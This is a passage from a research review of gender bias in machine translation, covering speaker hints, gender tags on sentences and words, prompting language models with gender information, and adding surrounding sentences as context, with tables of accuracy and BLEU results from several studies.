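| "I said" | 19.84 | 20.23 |
| "She said" | 20.80 | 20.97 |

The correct hint, "She said to them:", improved the score by 2.3 points. The incorrect "He said to them:" also improved it, by 0.83 points, so part of the gain is unrelated to gender. Moryossef and colleagues suspect that the word "said" pushes the system toward spoken language, which suits a comedy show.

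The hint "I said to them:", which doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, already accounts for 1.56 of the 2.3 points gained with the correct hint, "She said to them:". Changing "I" to "she" adds the remaining 0.74, and changing "I" to "he" subtracts 0.73. On this estimate, about a third of the improvement comes from stating that the speaker is a woman. The rest comes from the added words and from the information that she is addressing several people.

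An analysis of the Hebrew verbs supports this reading. Adding "I said" left the share of feminine verbs about the same as with no hint, so the higher BLEU score must have had another cause. "He said" lowered the share, and "She said" raised it most of the way to the level in the subtitles. The hint therefore controls gender, although some verbs that should have been feminine were still masculine.

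The same researchers tried the method in ten languages, with one sentence in each. It produced the right forms in Hebrew, Spanish, French, Italian, Romanian and Polish. In Portuguese, Russian and Catalan, the translation was masculine even after "She said:". In Czech it was feminine even after "He said:", perhaps because the test sentence, "I gave her the flower", mentions a woman. One sentence per language is too few to estimate how often the method works, but the failures show that users can't rely on it without checking the output.

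They also added the hint to the French test sets from the parliamentary experiment. Google Translate's score rose from 39.02 to 39.95 for women and from 39.33 to 39.95 for men. Both results are higher than the tagged system's, but Google Translate already scored higher without the hint, so this doesn't show that a hint works better than a tag.

### Labelling speakers and listeners from the translation

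In a conversation, the listener's gender may matter much more than the speaker's. Arabic marks the gender of "you" on verbs and adjectives, so "You said it" has one translation for a man and another for a woman. Elaraby, Tawfik and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic*, examined 1,000 film subtitles by hand. The listener's gender affected the Arabic in 48.4% of them and the speaker's in 4.6%, so a tag for the speaker alone would have missed most of these cases.

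Subtitle files don't record who is talking to whom, so Elaraby and colleagues worked out the speakers' and listeners' genders from the Arabic translations. A program applied about a dozen rules. For example, if the Arabic has "I" followed by a masculine adjective, the speaker must be male. The Arabic alone was often ambiguous, because one written form can mean "I became", "you became" or "she became". Checking the English for "I" or "you" resolved many of these cases, raising the precision of the rules for male speakers from 80% to 92% and their recall from 19% to 52%. The rules still can't determine the speaker's gender from some sentences, such as "I consider myself a victim", because the Arabic word for "victim" is feminine whoever is speaking.

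The rules found a gender in 900,000 of 4 million sentences. The researchers trained a system on the full set and then trained it further on the 900,000, with the tags at the end of each English sentence. Their first attempt at this further training improved the gender-sensitive sentences by two BLEU points but made the translations worse overall. They avoided this only by reducing the learning rate to a tenth of the original.

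They also added a filter, because the further training had used only sentences in which gender makes a difference, and a tag on any other sentence might harm the translation. The filter used a second set of rules, this time for English, to find patterns such as "you are" followed by an adjective. Sentences that matched went to the adapted system, and the rest went to the original one. In the test, 300 of 1,300 sentences matched. The BLEU score for those 300 rose from 20.04 to 22.18, and the score for the whole test set rose from 20.49 to 21.07.

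This is a larger gain than most of those in the parliamentary experiment, as one would expect, because every tag in the 900,000 sentences goes with a gendered form in the Arabic, whereas most tags in Europarl go with sentences that would be the same for either gender. But the adapted system also had ten extra rounds of training on the kind of sentence it was tested on. Elaraby and colleagues didn't give another system the same extra training without tags, or test theirs with the wrong tags, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the tags.

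*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) also describes selecting training examples that contain words like "I" and "my", which made up 19.4% of the data. After GPT-4 had rewritten the translations to match the speaker's gender, two million of these examples, half from each gender, were enough to adapt the system.

### Where the speaker's gender comes from

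The speaker's gender can be read from the translation only in training data, where a translation already exists. When someone uses the system, the gender has to come from somewhere else. Savoldi and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey that this applies to the tags for French and Arabic and to the Hebrew hint. Sun and colleagues add that such information can be expensive to collect.

Savoldi and colleagues advise against guessing gender from first names, because it makes unauthorised assumptions about people's identity and can introduce new bias. The list of members behind the parliamentary experiment depends partly on such guesses. Rabinovich and colleagues found 2,618 of the 3,586 members in Wikidata, a public database. For another 860 they used a service that predicts gender from first names, a program that classifies photographs, or both, and they labelled the last 108 by hand. They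 estimate that 99.88% of the list is correct, because both tools agreed almost perfectly with Wikidata where they could compare them. So few errors would hardly affect the training of a model, but a mislabelled person would have the wrong tag on every sentence.

Speech translation systems can infer the speaker's gender from the voice. Elaraby and colleagues planned to do this, citing programs that identify men and women almost perfectly in clean recordings, though accuracy fell to 85% when children were included as a third group. Gaido and colleagues object that such a system is most likely to misgender transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. It also treats gender as a physical property of the speaker, they argue, and a more accurate classifier would still do so.

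Systems that translate directly from audio can pick up the speaker's gender from the voice without any tag. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied one such system in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*. It got 77% to 81% of feminine forms right, and 91% to 94% of masculine ones. They masked small parts of a recording to see which ones changed the gender of the translation, and the word "I" was often the most important. Although "I" is neutral in writing, the spoken word carries the sound of the speaker's voice, so the model can use it much as a text model uses "she". Resonances of the voice mattered more than its pitch, so altering the pitch of a recording would not be enough to hide the speaker's gender. Conti and colleagues stress that they don't recommend inferring gender from voices, even though it improves scores on tests like MuST-SHE.

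A gender tag doesn't always override the speaker's voice. Gaido and colleagues gave every speaker in their test the opposite tag, to simulate people whose voices don't match their gender. With a man's voice and a feminine tag, the Italian system used feminine forms only 46% of the time, compared with 70% when the voice was a woman's. With a woman's voice and a masculine tag, it used masculine forms 38% of the time. The separate models followed the stated gender more often, in 65% and 94% of cases. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (2023) reports partial success with steering the choice of gender during translation. A speaker who has told the system her gender may therefore still get masculine forms because of how she sounds, a problem that text systems don't have.

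Instead of guessing a speaker's gender, a system can use what people have said about themselves. Gaido and colleagues labelled 2,294 TED speakers by the pronouns in their official profiles. They treated these as the forms each speaker accepts, without drawing conclusions about identity. The labelling took a lot of manual work. They also had to leave out the few speakers who use "they", because the human translations had no consistent neutral forms for a model to learn from.

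Speakers' gender is still inferred from their voices, now in evaluation as well. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to determine the speaker's gender from the recording and give a low score to translations that don't reflect it. A system that correctly followed a speaker's stated gender would lose points under this prompt whenever the voice suggested a different one.

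## Tagging individual words with gender

A single tag for a whole sentence can't describe two people of different genders. Suppose a female doctor thanks a male nurse. The English is "The doctor thanked the nurse", and the Spanish should be "La doctora dio las gracias al enfermero". Either a FEMALE or a MALE tag would be wrong for one of them. Tags on individual words avoid the conflict, as in "The doctor (F) thanked the nurse (M)".

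This approach has two steps. A person or a program first determines each person's gender, and the translation system then expresses it. Research on word tags mostly concerns the second step, and often uses the gender labels in a test set to measure how well the system performs when it has the right information.

### Learning tags from the translations

Training a system to use word tags requires many sentences in which the words already have them, and nobody has labelled millions of sentences by hand. Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, took the labels from the human translations in the training data:

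1. A program for grammatical analysis labels each word of the translation as masculine, feminine, neuter or unknown.
2. An alignment program works out which source word each of these words translates.
3. Each source word receives the label of its translation. "Secretary" becomes feminine if the Latvian translator wrote "sekretāre" and masculine if the translator wrote "sekretārs".

The model represents each word piece with 512 numbers and its gender label with another eight. The labels cover objects as well as people. For example, "injury" is translated into Latvian as "trauma" when its label is feminine and as the synonym "ievainojums" when its label is masculine. Because a label often reveals which word the human translator chose, training strongly favors using the labels.

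BLEU scores rose by 1.8 to 4.5 points when the researchers took the gender labels from the reference translations. No user would see this gain, because those labels come from the translation that the system is supposed to produce.

In practice most words have no label when someone uses the system. To prepare the model for this, Stafanovičs and colleagues changed the labels of randomly chosen words to "unknown" during training, and added a second copy of the data in which every label was unknown. With no labels at all, the model's BLEU scores were about the same as an ordinary system's, except in Russian, where the score fell by 0.4 points.

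For people, the user or another program supplies the label. The method assumes that a word's grammatical gender matches the person's gender, which is usually true. The researchers tested it on WinoMT in five languages, with training sets of 3.6 million to 64.1 million sentence pairs, and trained another Latvian system on a larger private dataset. They took the correct tags from the test's own labels, then tried tags from AllenNLP, a free tool that works out which person a pronoun refers to. These are the accuracies in percent:

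| English into | Ordinary system | Correct tags | Tags from AllenNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| French | 48.6 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Russian | 32.3 | 55.9 | 51.4 |
| Lithuanian | 38.0 | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| Latvian | 27.9 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
| Latvian, larger dataset | 42.0 | 55.1 | 49.9 |

Tags helped in every language, and automatic tags scored only 3 to 8 points below correct ones. Latvian scores are low even with correct tags, but much of the shortfall has little to do with gender, because WinoMT counts nearly all translations in which it finds no masculine or feminine form as errors. The precision and recall in the paper imply that it found such a form in only about 56% of the ordinary system's Latvian translations, and in about 78% with the larger dataset.

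The automatic tags brought back some of the stereotyping. In German, correct tags reduced the stereotype gap from 14.4 points to 1.7, but AllenNLP's tags reduced it only to 11.1. In French, the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.8 with correct tags and to 10.1 with AllenNLP's. Since the translation system is the same with both sets of tags, most of the remaining gap probably comes from AllenNLP, which seems to link "she" to a nurse more readily than to a mechanic.

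### The other person in the sentence

These accuracies share a weakness of WinoMT, which originally checked only the gender given to the person the pronoun refers to. A system could make everyone feminine in sentences with "she" or "her" and everyone masculine in sentences with "he" or "his". It would be right in all 3,648 sentences about a man or a woman, or 94% of the test, without working out whom the pronoun refers to. Its gender gap and stereotype gap would be close to zero.

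Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, added a check for whether a gender signal meant for one person spreads to another. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" refers to the developer, and the designer could be a man or a woman. The check counts how often the designer's translation also takes the pronoun's gender. If this happens much more often after a change to the system, the signal has spread.

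They fine-tuned existing English-German and English-Spanish systems on tiny artificial datasets. The starting point was a set of 388 short sentences from an earlier paper by Saunders and Byrne, half masculine and half feminine. They made four tagged versions of it:

| Training set | Typical English sentence | Signs of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged | the trainer finished her work | Pronoun |
| Tag and pronoun | the trainer (F) finished her work | Tag and pronoun |
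| Tag only | the trainer (F) finished the work | Tag |
| Two people | the trainer (F) and the choreographer (M) finished the work | A tag for each person |
| Word list | the trainer (F), the choreographer (M) | A tag for each person |

None of the occupations in these sets occurs in WinoMT, so the models couldn't just memorise the right forms. Fine-tuning took only 64 updates on about 256 word pieces each. Afterwards, a safeguard called lattice rescoring let the models change only the gender of words in the original system's translation, which kept BLEU within 0.3 points of its original value.

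For the tagged versions, the researchers put the correct tag on the person the pronoun refers to and left the other person untagged. In the results, "spread" is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the other person takes the pronoun's gender:

| Training set | German accuracy (%) | German spread | Spanish accuracy (%) | Spanish spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 60.1 | – | 49.6 | – |
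| Untagged | 82.3 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 29.7 |
| Tag and pronoun | 81.7 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
| Tag only | 84.1 | 24.2 | 70.9 | 13.2 |
| Two people | 77.4 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 0.3 |
| Word list | 80.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 8.7 |

Training on the untagged set raised accuracy in German by 22 points, but the other person also took the pronoun's gender 27.4 points more often. The model had largely learned to use one gender for the whole sentence, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Models trained on the untagged set or the set with tags and pronouns even gave the pronoun's gender to the other person more often than to the right one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the models applied it to whoever came first, since the other person comes first in about two thirds of the WinoMT sentences.

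Attaching the tag to the right word was not enough to prevent this. Training on the tag-only set still left a spread of 24.2 points in German, because each sentence in it mentions only one person and the model doesn't have to learn which words a tag applies to. In the two-person set it does, since applying one tag to the whole sentence would give one of the two people the wrong gender. Training on that set nearly eliminated the spread in both languages. Compared with the untagged set, accuracy was a few points lower in German and 14 points higher in Spanish.

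Stafanovičs and colleagues did not check how their system translated the second person in each WinoMT sentence. They trained it on real sentences containing words of different genders, which could have taught it that a tag applies to only one word, but their WinoMT scores don't show whether it learned this.

### Control without a new default

A low spread doesn't mean that the system treats the second person fairly. It means that the tag made little difference to them, so the designer in the example gets whatever gender the original system would have chosen. The same is true of the main person when there is no tag. Saunders and colleagues ran the fine-tuned models on WinoMT without tags, with tags from a program and with the correct tags. These are the accuracies in percent:

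| Training set | German, no tags | German, automatic | German, correct | Spanish, no tags | Spanish, automatic | Spanish, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and pronoun | 81.5 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| Tag only | 71.2 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 52.1 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| Two people | 57.5 | 79.9 | 77.4 | 47.9 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Word list | 60.5 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 48.5 | 80.6 | 83.1 |

Without tags, the two-person model scores 57.5% in German, slightly below the 60.1% of the system it came from. In Spanish it scores 47.9%, compared with 49.6%. Its training sentences had no gendered pronouns, so it learned to follow tags but nothing new about "she" and "he". Tags therefore let users choose the gender a translation gives a person, but anyone who doesn't use them gets about the same translations as before.

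The pronouns in the training sentences explain why the set with both tags and pronouns seems to be an exception. The model trained on this set scores 81.5% in German without any tags, and adding the correct tags raises this by only 0.2 points. The spread is 26.6 points with or without tags.

TowerPlus shows a similar combination without any tags. In all four target languages, it followed the pronoun best and also had the strongest masculine default of the models Manna and colleagues tested.

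The automatic tags in the table come from RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained to decide what a pronoun refers to. It agreed with WinoMT's labels in 84% of sentences, with no difference between men and women or between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Accuracy with its tags was usually within three points of accuracy with the correct ones. The spread increased a little, from 0.3 to 6.4 points for the two-person model in Spanish, perhaps because some tags were on the wrong person. The task was fairly easy, because each WinoMT sentence has only one pronoun and two people it could refer to.

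### Neutral endings

A tag can also specify a form that is neither masculine nor feminine. Spanish and German have no generally accepted form of this kind for most occupations, so Saunders and colleagues added sentences with a neutral tag to each training set and, in the translations, replaced the article and the noun's ending with placeholders. Someone could later swap these for real forms, such as the "-e" ending that some Spanish speakers use instead of "-o" and "-a".

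They tested this on 1,826 WinoMT sentences with "they" or "their". The original systems were right 2.7% of the time in German and 4.2% in Spanish. The best Spanish result was 56.5%, from the word-list set, with a spread of 0.7 points. The best German result was 27.3%, from the set with tags and pronouns, with a spread of 28.2 points. Most of the test's occupations never appeared in training with a placeholder ending, so the models usually had to form the neutral word without an example.

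Without tags, the Spanish model reached only 6.4%. Spanish uses "su" for "his", "her" and "their", so the new endings were the only sign of "their" in the Spanish half of its training sentences. German has separate words for "his" and "her", and the researchers had added a placeholder for a neutral pronoun. This may be why the untagged set did somewhat better in German, at 13.5%.

Large language models can use real neutral endings without fine-tuning, though not reliably. In *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) asked four models to translate English into Italian with either an asterisk or the letter "ə" in place of gendered endings. Their test has 841 sentences, and its reference translations contain placeholders so researchers can insert whichever ending they want to test.

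When simply told to use the asterisk, GPT-4 wrote 43 of every 100 expected words with the right neutral ending. It also put about 46 asterisks on words where the test didn't expect one. Some of these may be acceptable synonyms, but others are clearly mistakes. The open model Mixtral, for example, translated "remain silent" as "rimanerə in silenziə", with neutral endings on a verb and on the word for silence. Without examples, TowerInstruct produced no neutral endings. GPT-4 did best with "ə" and eight example translations, getting 59 of every 100 expected words right, but it still produced about 47 unexpected endings.

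### Stating gender in a prompt

With language models, a user can also state a masculine or feminine gender in the prompt. This could help because the models can get gender wrong even when the sentence gives it. In a comparison with older systems, Manna and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised TowerInstruct's accuracy for women on WinoMT from 23.3% to 52.0%, so the model still got the gender of nearly half the women wrong.

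In *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested a two-step method on English sentences from WinoBias, one of the two sources of WinoMT. Three Llama models and two Qwen models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, translated the sentences into German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

In the first step, a language model reads the sentence and completes a statement such as "the gender of 'carpenter' is". The researchers compare the perplexity of "male" and "female", which measures how unexpected an answer is:

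PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | everything before wᵢ))

Here n is the number of word pieces in the answer and P is the probability the model gives each piece. If the answer is a single piece, the perplexity is 1/P, so the method chooses the more probable answer. In the second step, the translation prompt includes the result either as a tag, "carpenter (female)", or in plain words, "Use the feminine form for 'carpenter'". If the prompt uses a tag, a program removes the translated bracket from the output.

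Llama 3.3 70B gave the right gender in 99.34% of cases in the first step, but the task was easy because the researchers only asked about the person the pronoun refers to. A model that answered "female" whenever it saw "she" or "her" would always have been right. Outside a test set, the system isn't told which person the pronoun refers to. RoBERTa's 84% came from a harder task, in which it had to choose between the two people.

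Tran and colleagues scored the translations with CometKiwi 22, the quality metric that Zaranis and colleagues showed makes more errors for women than for men. Tags improved the score in 18 of 20 combinations of model and language, by an average of 0.45 points over all 20. Plain words improved it in 14, by an average of 0.23. The study's best control used deliberately wrong gender tags, which lowered the score in all 20 combinations, by an average of 0.66 points, so the gains depend on the correct gender and not just on a longer prompt.

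The researchers knew the metric was biased, so they also had Llama 3.3 70B compare the tagged translations with those from the ordinary prompt. It rated the tagged translation better in 40% to 58% of cases and the ordinary one better in 10% to 23%. But Llama's instructions included the requested gender and told it to consider whether the translation complied, so the comparison largely measures whether the translation models followed the prompt. A direct count of correct genders would have been easier to interpret.

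Neither score covers the gender given to the other person in the sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a mechanic solves a problem for an editor "and she charged a thousand dollars". The mechanic is a woman, and the editor's gender is unspecified. The ordinary prompt produced a male mechanic and a female editor in Italian. With a tag on the mechanic, both were women. Tran and colleagues describe this translation as the most accurate of the three. That is true for the mechanic, but nothing in the English indicates that the editor is a woman.

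Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, did check both people, using the extended version of WinoMT that Saunders and colleagues had made. Their prompts contain phrases such as "for the developer, use she/her". They always asked for the person without a pronoun to have the opposite gender from the other person, so a system that used one gender for the whole sentence would fail. ChatGPT 3.5 had these accuracies in Spanish:

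| Prompt gives the gender of | Person with the pronoun (%) | Other person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| The other person only | 39.2 | 93.9 |
| Both people | 84.3 | 91.1 |

Stating only the other person's gender made the model less accurate for the person whose gender was already clear from the sentence. Lee and colleagues call this gender interference. Saunders and colleagues had found the same problem in fine-tuned systems, but this model takes instructions in ordinary language. Stating both genders gave the best overall result in French and Italian too, and with both Llama 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. It helped even for the person whose gender the model could have worked out from the pronoun.

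The same test revealed a much more extreme case in an older type of system. Lee and colleagues evaluated a translation model from their earlier work that had been fine-tuned to use gender cues. In Spanish, fine-tuning had raised its accuracy for the person with the pronoun from 72.0% to 91.2%, which would look like an excellent result on the original WinoMT. However, the share of its translations that gave the other person the opposite gender had fallen from 34.0% to 3.0%.

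Interference also occurs when the sentence doesn't give either person's gender. In these sentences, both language models were less accurate when the prompt asked for a man and a woman than when it asked for two people of the same gender. Accuracy fell most for feminine forms, by up to 24 points.

Lee and colleagues also had ChatGPT state the gender itself before translating. They used MT-GenEval examples in which the gender cue is in the previous sentence. Adding this step to a prompt with examples raised accuracy for women by 4.6 points in Spanish, 1.5 in French and 3.6 in Italian. Giving the model the gender directly led to higher accuracy in all three languages.

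### Labels for real text

Most of these experiments use short sentences with two people, one pronoun and a known answer. Real text has more people, and several words can refer to each of them, so the tags need to show which words refer to the same person. *ConGA* provides rules for this in English and Italian. Annotators tag each English word that refers to a person as M, F or, if the context leaves the gender open, A for ambiguous. A number identifies the person, so F1 and A2 in the same sentence refer to two different people. In Italian, annotators tag only the words whose form shows a gender. Names count as ambiguous unless they belong to a well-known public figure.

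These labels are for evaluating translations and are not given to the translation systems. A linguist applied them to sentences from TED talks and to Italian translations by TowerInstruct and the older model mBART. Of the 1,559 labels in the English text, 909 were A. A tagging system could not assign a gender to the words labeled A without information from outside the sentence.

Comparing the labels for each person across the two languages separates errors from defaults:

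| Gender in the English | Gender in the Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | Feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine | Masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine | Masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Masculine | Feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous | Feminine | 35 | 29 |

When the English made clear that someone was a woman and the Italian showed a gender, TowerInstruct got the gender right in 93% of cases and mBART in 78%. When the English left the gender open, TowerInstruct used the masculine in 86% of cases and mBART in 88%. Some translations were also inconsistent about a single person's gender. TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with a feminine word for "dry" and a masculine one for "nice".

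## Adding surrounding text as context

Information that is missing from a sentence is often in the text around it. Suppose a biography contains the sentences "She grew up in Leeds. The doctor retired in 2010." A system that translates each sentence separately has to guess the doctor's gender, but a system that receives both can work it out from "She". The main advantage over gender tags is that nobody has to label anything.

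The simplest method joins the previous sentence to the current one, with a special symbol between them, and translates the two as a single input. Other designs add a second encoder just for the context. In both cases, developers normally include context in the training data too, so that the model learns to use it.

Context affects gender through the model's probabilities. If the model always used the right form for each gender, the probability of "la médica" for "the doctor" in a sentence x with context c would be:

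P(médica | x, c) = P(woman | x, c)

A "she" in the context that clearly refers to the doctor should bring this probability close to 1. Context without such a cue can also change it. For example, a passage about a parliamentary debate might lower it from 0.3 to 0.1, because most of the people in the parliamentary training texts were men.

An instruction such as "translate without gender bias" may change which form a model chooses when the text doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but it doesn't add that information. A made-up context sentence can add it, as can the "She said" hint or a prompt that gives each person's gender, but someone has to know the gender first.

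### A gain without any context

Basta, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2020) tested the simple method from English to Spanish in *Towards Mitigating Gender Bias in a decoder-based Neural Machine Translation model*. Their model is a single decoder, like a language model. Basta (2022) gives the full results in *Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*.

The researchers trained three versions on 1.42 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. One received plain sentences, one received each sentence joined to the previous one, and one received a tag for the speaker's gender. They measured BLEU on 2,000 parliamentary sentences and on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women. They also ran WinoMT, including its gender gap (ΔG) and stereotype gap (ΔS):

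| Version | BLEU, parliament | BLEU, biographies | WinoMT accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences | 44.01 | 36.34 | 56.0 | 18.7 | 12.0 |
| Previous sentence | 45.10 | 36.55 | 61.0 | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Speaker tag | 44.18 | 36.51 | 52.5 | 22.2 | 15.5 |

The version with context was best on every measure. Basta attributes its smaller BLEU gain on the biographies to the test set, where neighbouring sentences aren't always consecutive in the original article. Context corrected the gender in some of the biographies. The plain version described the Catalan data analyst Míriam Hatibi as "un analista de datos catalán" (masculine), while the version with context described her as "una analista y activista catalana" (feminine).

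The WinoMT result is harder to explain, because WinoMT consists of isolated sentences and Basta and colleagues ran all three versions on it without adding anything. The model still became five points more accurate at choosing a gender from a pronoun in the same sentence, so training with context must have changed how it handles single sentences. Training on longer inputs may have taught it to connect words that are further apart. It may also have improved the model in some way unrelated to context.

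A second experiment in Basta's thesis didn't reproduce the gain. Along with each sentence, the model received an averaged vector summarizing the whole document. This raised BLEU by 0.39 points on news and 0.26 on TED talks, but WinoMT accuracy fell from 46.5% to 45.9% and from 45.4% to 45.2%, respectively. Each WinoMT sentence served as its own document.

### Context as regularisation

Savoldi and colleagues object in their 2021 survey that added context might help for reasons unrelated to gender, such as regularisation. Regularisation is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, so that it copes better with new sentences. One common form, dropout, switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Extra text could have a similar effect by making the input more varied.

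The objection rests on Kim, Tran and Ney (2019), *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?* They trained systems with and without the previous sentence as context, then examined all 1,625 test sentences where adding it brought the output closer to the human translation. Native-level speakers of Italian and German could trace only 122 of these improvements (7.5%) to anything in the context, and only 23 of those involved coreference, the kind of link that matters for gender.

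Stronger dropout then removed the advantage of adding context. It raised the ordinary English-Italian system from 31.4 to 33.7 BLEU and the system with context from 32.5 to 33.5. The German results followed the same pattern, and context also gave no gain when the researchers used a much larger training set.

This doesn't fully apply to Basta and colleagues' model, because the systems that improved in Kim and colleagues' experiments had separate components for processing the context. When Kim and colleagues joined the two sentences, as Basta and colleagues did, BLEU stayed almost the same. Agreement could also improve without changing BLEU much.

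In *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct control by giving some models the real previous sentence, some a string of random words, and some the same fixed sentence every time. Translating from English to German, one design scored 28.9 without context, 29.7 with real context, 29.9 with random words and 29.3 with the fixed sentence. Another design, trained on real context, scored 30.7 when tested with context and 31.1 when tested without it. This resembles the WinoMT result, where a model trained with context did better even though it had none at test time.

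Li and colleagues measured BLEU rather than gender. *A Case Study on Context Encoding in Multi-Encoder based Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2023) comes closer to measuring gender by testing pronoun translation, and found that models did well on this test even when the context was random. It also questions whether the context encoder acts as a source of noise, so the reason for the improvement remains unsettled.

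The same control would separate the two explanations for Basta and colleagues' result. A fourth version would be trained with a random sentence from another document added to every sentence. If it also gained five points on WinoMT, the content of the added sentence would be irrelevant to the gain. Testing all the versions on sentences whose gender cue is in the previous sentence would also help, since only a model that has learned to use context could do well there. Each version would need several training runs, because the difference between two single runs can be partly chance.

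### Context added only at translation time

Regularisation happens during training, so it can't explain an improvement in a finished model. In *How sensitive are translation systems to extra contexts?*, Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2022) added context to two finished models, OPUS-MT and M2M-100. They wrote 87 templates for context sentences that make a person's gender explicit. One gives the pronouns of the doctor "in the next sentence". The model translates the context and the original sentence together, separated by a hash sign, and a program then deletes the translated context. The original sentences already contain a pronoun, so the context only repeats the information more plainly.

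The most striking results come from a program that compares the gender in the source with the gender in the translation and, if they differ, tries up to 87 templates one after another until they match. With OPUS-MT, this raised WinoMT accuracy in German from 60.6% to 82.1%. But so many attempts would produce many correct forms even if context had little reliable effect. If each template had an independent 2% chance of changing the gender, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.98⁸⁷, or 83%, of cases. A program that can already identify the right gender could also put it in a tag, if the model had learned to use tags.

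The average over all templates is a better guide to what context does. These are the WinoMT accuracies in percent, including averages with a colon as the separator:

| Model and language | No context | Average, hash sign | Average, colon | Search, hash sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, German | 60.6 | 62.1 | 65.4 | 82.1 |
| OPUS-MT, French | 57.7 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 73.6 |
| OPUS-MT, Spanish | 60.1 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 76.8 |
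| M2M-100, German | 58.7 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 80.7 |
| M2M-100, French | 49.4 | 54.0 | 58.5 | 76.8 |
| M2M-100, Spanish | 56.6 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 85.4 |

With the hash sign, the average template changed accuracy by −1.1 to +4.6 points. The colon raised accuracy by 1.3 to 11.4 points but lowered BLEU by one to three points on a separate set of sentences, so Sharma and colleagues recommend the hash sign.

Some of the effect is clearly not due to chance, because in German every template corrected the same 10.6% of the sentences that OPUS-MT had first got wrong. Those sentences make up 4.2% of the whole test, but the average net gain was only 1.5 points, so the added context must also have spoiled some translations that had been right. The experiment supports the idea that models can take gender from context, but it doesn't explain why Basta and colleagues' model improved without any context.

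### When the cue is in the previous sentence

WinoMT doesn't test whether a model finds a gender cue in another sentence. In *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024) compared ordinary systems with systems that also read the previous sentence, using the part of MT-GenEval in which only that sentence indicates the gender. They mainly measured how often a model assigns the correct translation a higher probability than one that differs only in gender.

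From English to German, context raised accuracy on this measure from 54.2% to 69.3%. Accuracy for women rose from 16.4% to 47.1%, while accuracy for men barely changed, going from 92.0% to 91.5%. This is much stronger evidence than the WinoMT gain that the model uses context to choose gender, because a model that simply produced more feminine forms everywhere would have become less accurate for men. Results for French were similar, with accuracy rising from 14.2% to 42.1% for women and from 92.6% to 96.4% for men.

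Even with this improvement, the systems still did not translate most of the women correctly. In the translations that the German system produced, the share with correct feminine forms rose from 4.9% to 22.9%, and the share with wrong masculine ones fell from 66.7% to 47.8%. The rest contained neither. In one example, the context "She is a divorced single mother" changed the translation for the nurse's aide Levavasseur from "ein ausgebildeter Pflegeassistent" to "eine ausgebildete Krankenschwester". This corrected the gender but also changed her job, because "Krankenschwester" means nurse. In the French test, an air force officer remained "un officier" although the previous sentence mentioned "her high visibility" in recruitment advertisements.

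Gete and Etchegoyhen then divided the professions by stereotype. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Person | German, no context | German, context | French, no context | French, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a stereotypically female job | 17.3 | 56.0 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| Woman in a stereotypically male job | 18.0 | 40.0 | 8.7 | 30.9 |
| Man in a stereotypically female job | 88.7 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 96.7 |
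| Man in a stereotypically male job | 97.3 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

Context helped women in both kinds of job, but helped those in stereotypically female jobs more. In German, the two groups of women started level and ended 16 points apart. In French, the gap grew from 12.6 points to 18.5. Gete and Etchegoyhen conclude that context can maintain or even amplify bias.

That is a fair description of the German result for the stereotype, but the masculine default became much weaker at the same time. The French result is less clear. The percentages imply about 150 sentences in each group, so a six-point change in the gap could easily be chance. The ratio between the groups also fell, from 2.4 to 1.6, so bias measured that way decreased. A plausible explanation for both results is that the effects of a cue and a stereotype add up. A "she" in the previous sentence makes the feminine form more probable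 for every profession, but it more often raises the probability enough for the system to choose that form when the profession is already associated with women.

### Context that makes the default stronger

The same researchers also tested context that contained no usable cue, in translation from Basque to Spanish. Basque pronouns don't show gender, and the correct gender appeared only in the Spanish version of the previous sentence, which the systems didn't receive. A system that sees only the Basque gets the same input whether the right answer is "él" or "ella", so it makes the same choice both times and is right exactly half the time. The informative measure is therefore how often it chooses the masculine.

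On sentences from parliamentary debates, the ordinary system chose the masculine in 90% of cases, and adding the previous sentence as context raised this to 98%. In one example, the Basque for "in this case, regretting your situation, he or she is right" became feminine in Spanish without context, but masculine after a sentence about someone's partner in government.

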